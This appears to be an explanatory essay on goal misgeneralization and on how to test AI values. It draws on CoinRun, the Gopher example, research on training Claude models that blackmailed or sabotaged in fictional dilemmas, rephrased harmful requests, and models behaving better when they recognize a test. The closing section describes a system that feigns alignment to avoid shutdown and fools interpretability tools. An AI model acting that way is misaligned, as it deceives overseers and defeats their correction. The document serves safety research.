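When two rules give the same answer in every training case, only a case where they disagree can show which one a system learned. Li and Webb's networks looked equally good until the researchers reversed the roles of the tokens. Similarly, o3's unintended rules for grid puzzles fitted every demonstration but often failed on the next grid.

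Goals raise the same problem, because a system may learn an unintended goal that called for the same actions as the intended one throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains both cases the same way. Training selects a function that scores well on the training data, but two functions can score equally well there and differ on new inputs. Training may produce either one, depending on chance and on the kinds of solution the network learns most easily.

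*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of acting are optimal for both in every training situation. A system trained there may keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The proof shows that this can happen but does not establish how often.

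### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. The researchers trained a small network on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. In these levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

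They then put the coin in random places. The network (the "agent") still avoided obstacles and monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. So it kept its skill in the changed levels but didn't pursue the intended goal of getting the coin.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. This was only slightly better than a program that moved or jumped to the right at random, which got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin was often in its way. The researchers think the agent probably did better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in view behind it.

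Moving the coin did not show exactly what the agent had learned, because "go right" and "go to the wall" still led to the same place. So Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape. Each test can distinguish only between the goals that the researchers thought to compare.

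Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the researchers already knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the problem, though they point out that designers would have to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

### Why robust analogy scores are no evidence about goals

A system can fail in a new setting because it lacks the skill or because it has the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully,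 even though it could observe that it was losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

The distinction is less clear in Shah and colleagues' example from a language model. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown values, such as j + o − 6, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for any value you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering". Shah and colleagues call the second a misgeneralized goal, but "unintended rule" would describe it equally well. They define a goal by what the model's behaviour achieves, without assuming that the model represents the goal or wants anything.

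None of these researchers discusses analogy tests, but their results suggest how to interpret high scores on the variants. The relevant ratio is

P(high score | intended goal) / P(high score | some other goal)

A model that can find the next letter in any alphabet will usually do so when asked, whether or not it would be honest when honesty put it at a disadvantage. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score should hardly change anyone's view of the model's goals. GPT-5.4's near-perfect results on the permuted alphabet are evidence only of a skill. Greater skill can also make a wrong goal more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent mainly causes accidents, whereas a capable one can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

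### Teaching a language model good conduct

The coin experiment is still a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization and appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But language models learn their values differently, first from a huge amount of text and then from further training on how to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far that further training generalizes. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or reach its assigned goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

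The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these tests after different kinds of training.

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Good choices in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3 |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

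In the training data in the last row, the user faces the ethical choice and the AI only gives advice, which is quite different from the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. It also carried over better to a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct can work better than only showing examples of it.

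The experiment does not fully separate the effects of subject matter and better answers. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why, but Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the test-like dilemmas. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no further training. The advice format alone therefore seems to have contributed little, and well-reasoned answers seem to have mattered most.

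The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In another set of experiments, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They are unsure which features of the stories caused the drop.

In a test that amounts to a counterfactual variant, Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in a story about sabotaging cancer research but kept the dilemma the same. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude. They infer that part of the model's good conduct was tied to the character "Claude", and that without the name it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from other text, including science fiction.

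This fits a broader assessment from Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The assessment is based on the team's experience, not a measured rate.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results don't necessarily conflict with Lindsey's assessment, because each method targeted one failure that public benchmarks could already measure,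 so the training may not have had to generalize very far.

### Rewording a harmful request

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of safety tests more systematically in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

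No single form of the requests drew the most unsafe answers from every model. Average rates of unsafe answers changed little between forms, but many individual answers changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original form and to a smaller share in every other form, yet it answered 27.8% of them unsafely in at least one form. Across the five models, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

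Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times with two of the models. The safety verdict never changed, so random variation can't explain the difference for those two. They also checked whether each new version kept the harmful intent, and excluding those that had lost it hardly changed the results.

When the researchers reworded 250 harmless requests, models refused 6% to 18% that they had answered in the original form. The harmless requests were not matched to the harmful ones, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But errors in both directions suggest that the models sometimes misjudged what a request was for. That is partly a failure of skill, so the errors do not by themselves show that the models' commitment to safety is shallow.

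### Lessons for designing such tests

These safety studies do not draw on the analogy experiments, so the lessons from comparing the two are inferences, not the researchers' findings.

Tests of values need new variants as much as puzzles do. As Kutasov and colleagues point out, these tests stop being useful if developers train on similar cases, because such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

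Tests of values need comprehension checks as much as letter-string tests do. For a reworded request, researchers could separately ask the model what the request is for and whether it is harmful. A model that answers correctly but still helps with a harmful request has a different problem from one that misread it. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, the equivalent check is whether it can reach the moved coin. Shah and colleagues define a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could have achieved the intended goal.

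Human participants are a less useful control in tests of values than in puzzles, because researchers mostly want to know whether a model behaves acceptably, not whether it behaves like an average person. Matched controls can partly replace them, for example by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length and style. Researchers should also calculate the score that following the unintended rule would produce, as Armstrong and colleagues did for the rule "move right".

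Several test cases per rule are better than one, and the cases should differ in kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, make this argument mathematically. They represent what people want from a system as a large collection of requirements. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, and another to avoid rare hazards. Each requirement has its own set of situations, a measure of how badly the system does in them (the loss), and a limit on the acceptable loss. The violation of a requirement is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the limit, or zero if it stays within the limit. They then define

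misalignment gap = average violation over all requirements − average violation over the training requirements

A large gap means that success in training overstates how well the system meets the requirements as a whole. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that one can estimate the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by sampling

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

requirements from the whole collection and testing 1/ε examples of each, with both numbers rounded up. The method also needs the same number of tests on the training requirements. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, N is 3,506, but each requirement needs only ten examples.

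These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, though they may be more than necessary. They are still a reason to put most of the effort into covering different requirements rather than adding examples of the same one. By the same reasoning, we would learn more about a general skill from a few problems in each of many kinds of variant than from 600 problems in one permuted alphabet. But the guarantee assumes random sampling from the whole collection, and nobody has a complete list of what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is an open problem.

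Zhou and colleagues' results show why researchers should report how often a model behaves well in every version of a case, as well as averages. The ConceptARC-100 study reported a similar measure, how often a model solved all ten grids.

Researchers can examine a model's stated reasons and its internal activity, but neither shows its goal directly. After training on the constitution, the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think". Lindsey is concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

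Internal measurements can mislead too. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was high near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, which correctly suggested that the agent was not pursuing the coin. But the estimate was highest just before the wall, and the agent went straight through the wall. Someone looking only at the estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop before it.

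### Where the comparison breaks down

People largely agree on how to continue a simple letter string, but there is no comparable answer key for goals. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned to be informative even when that does harm, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

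Grading is also less certain in safety tests, many of which use another language model to judge the answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions, without changing their meaning, substantially changed how many answers it classed as harmful. A safety score can therefore change because of the judge as well as the model being tested. The study had no human verdicts to show which wording gave better judgments.

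A value is also harder to specify than a puzzle rule. "Replace the last letter with the next one in the list" leaves little room for dispute, but nobody has turned "drive safely and comfortably" into a complete formula. Unlike most puzzle rules, values can conflict. A model that breaks a confidence to prevent harm may have learned both to keep confidences and to prevent harm, and ranked the two, perhaps correctly, so its behavior does not show that it failed to learn the first.

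The most serious difference between testing skills and testing goals is that a model's behaviour may change if it recognizes a test of its goals. Knowing that a letter-string problem is a test does not help a model find the next letter, but knowing that its conduct is being checked may be enough to make it behave well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The intervention may disturb the model in other ways, so 8% is not necessarily how often it would misbehave in real use, but the increase is a reason not to rely on the original result of zero.

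Shah and colleagues describe the extreme case, a system with the wrong goal that behaves well throughout training to avoid being shut down by its developers. In any test it recognizes, this system acts the same as one that always does what its developers want. To tell the two apart, researchers need tests that the system cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from inside it. Shah and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might also learn to fool the tools used to examine its internals.
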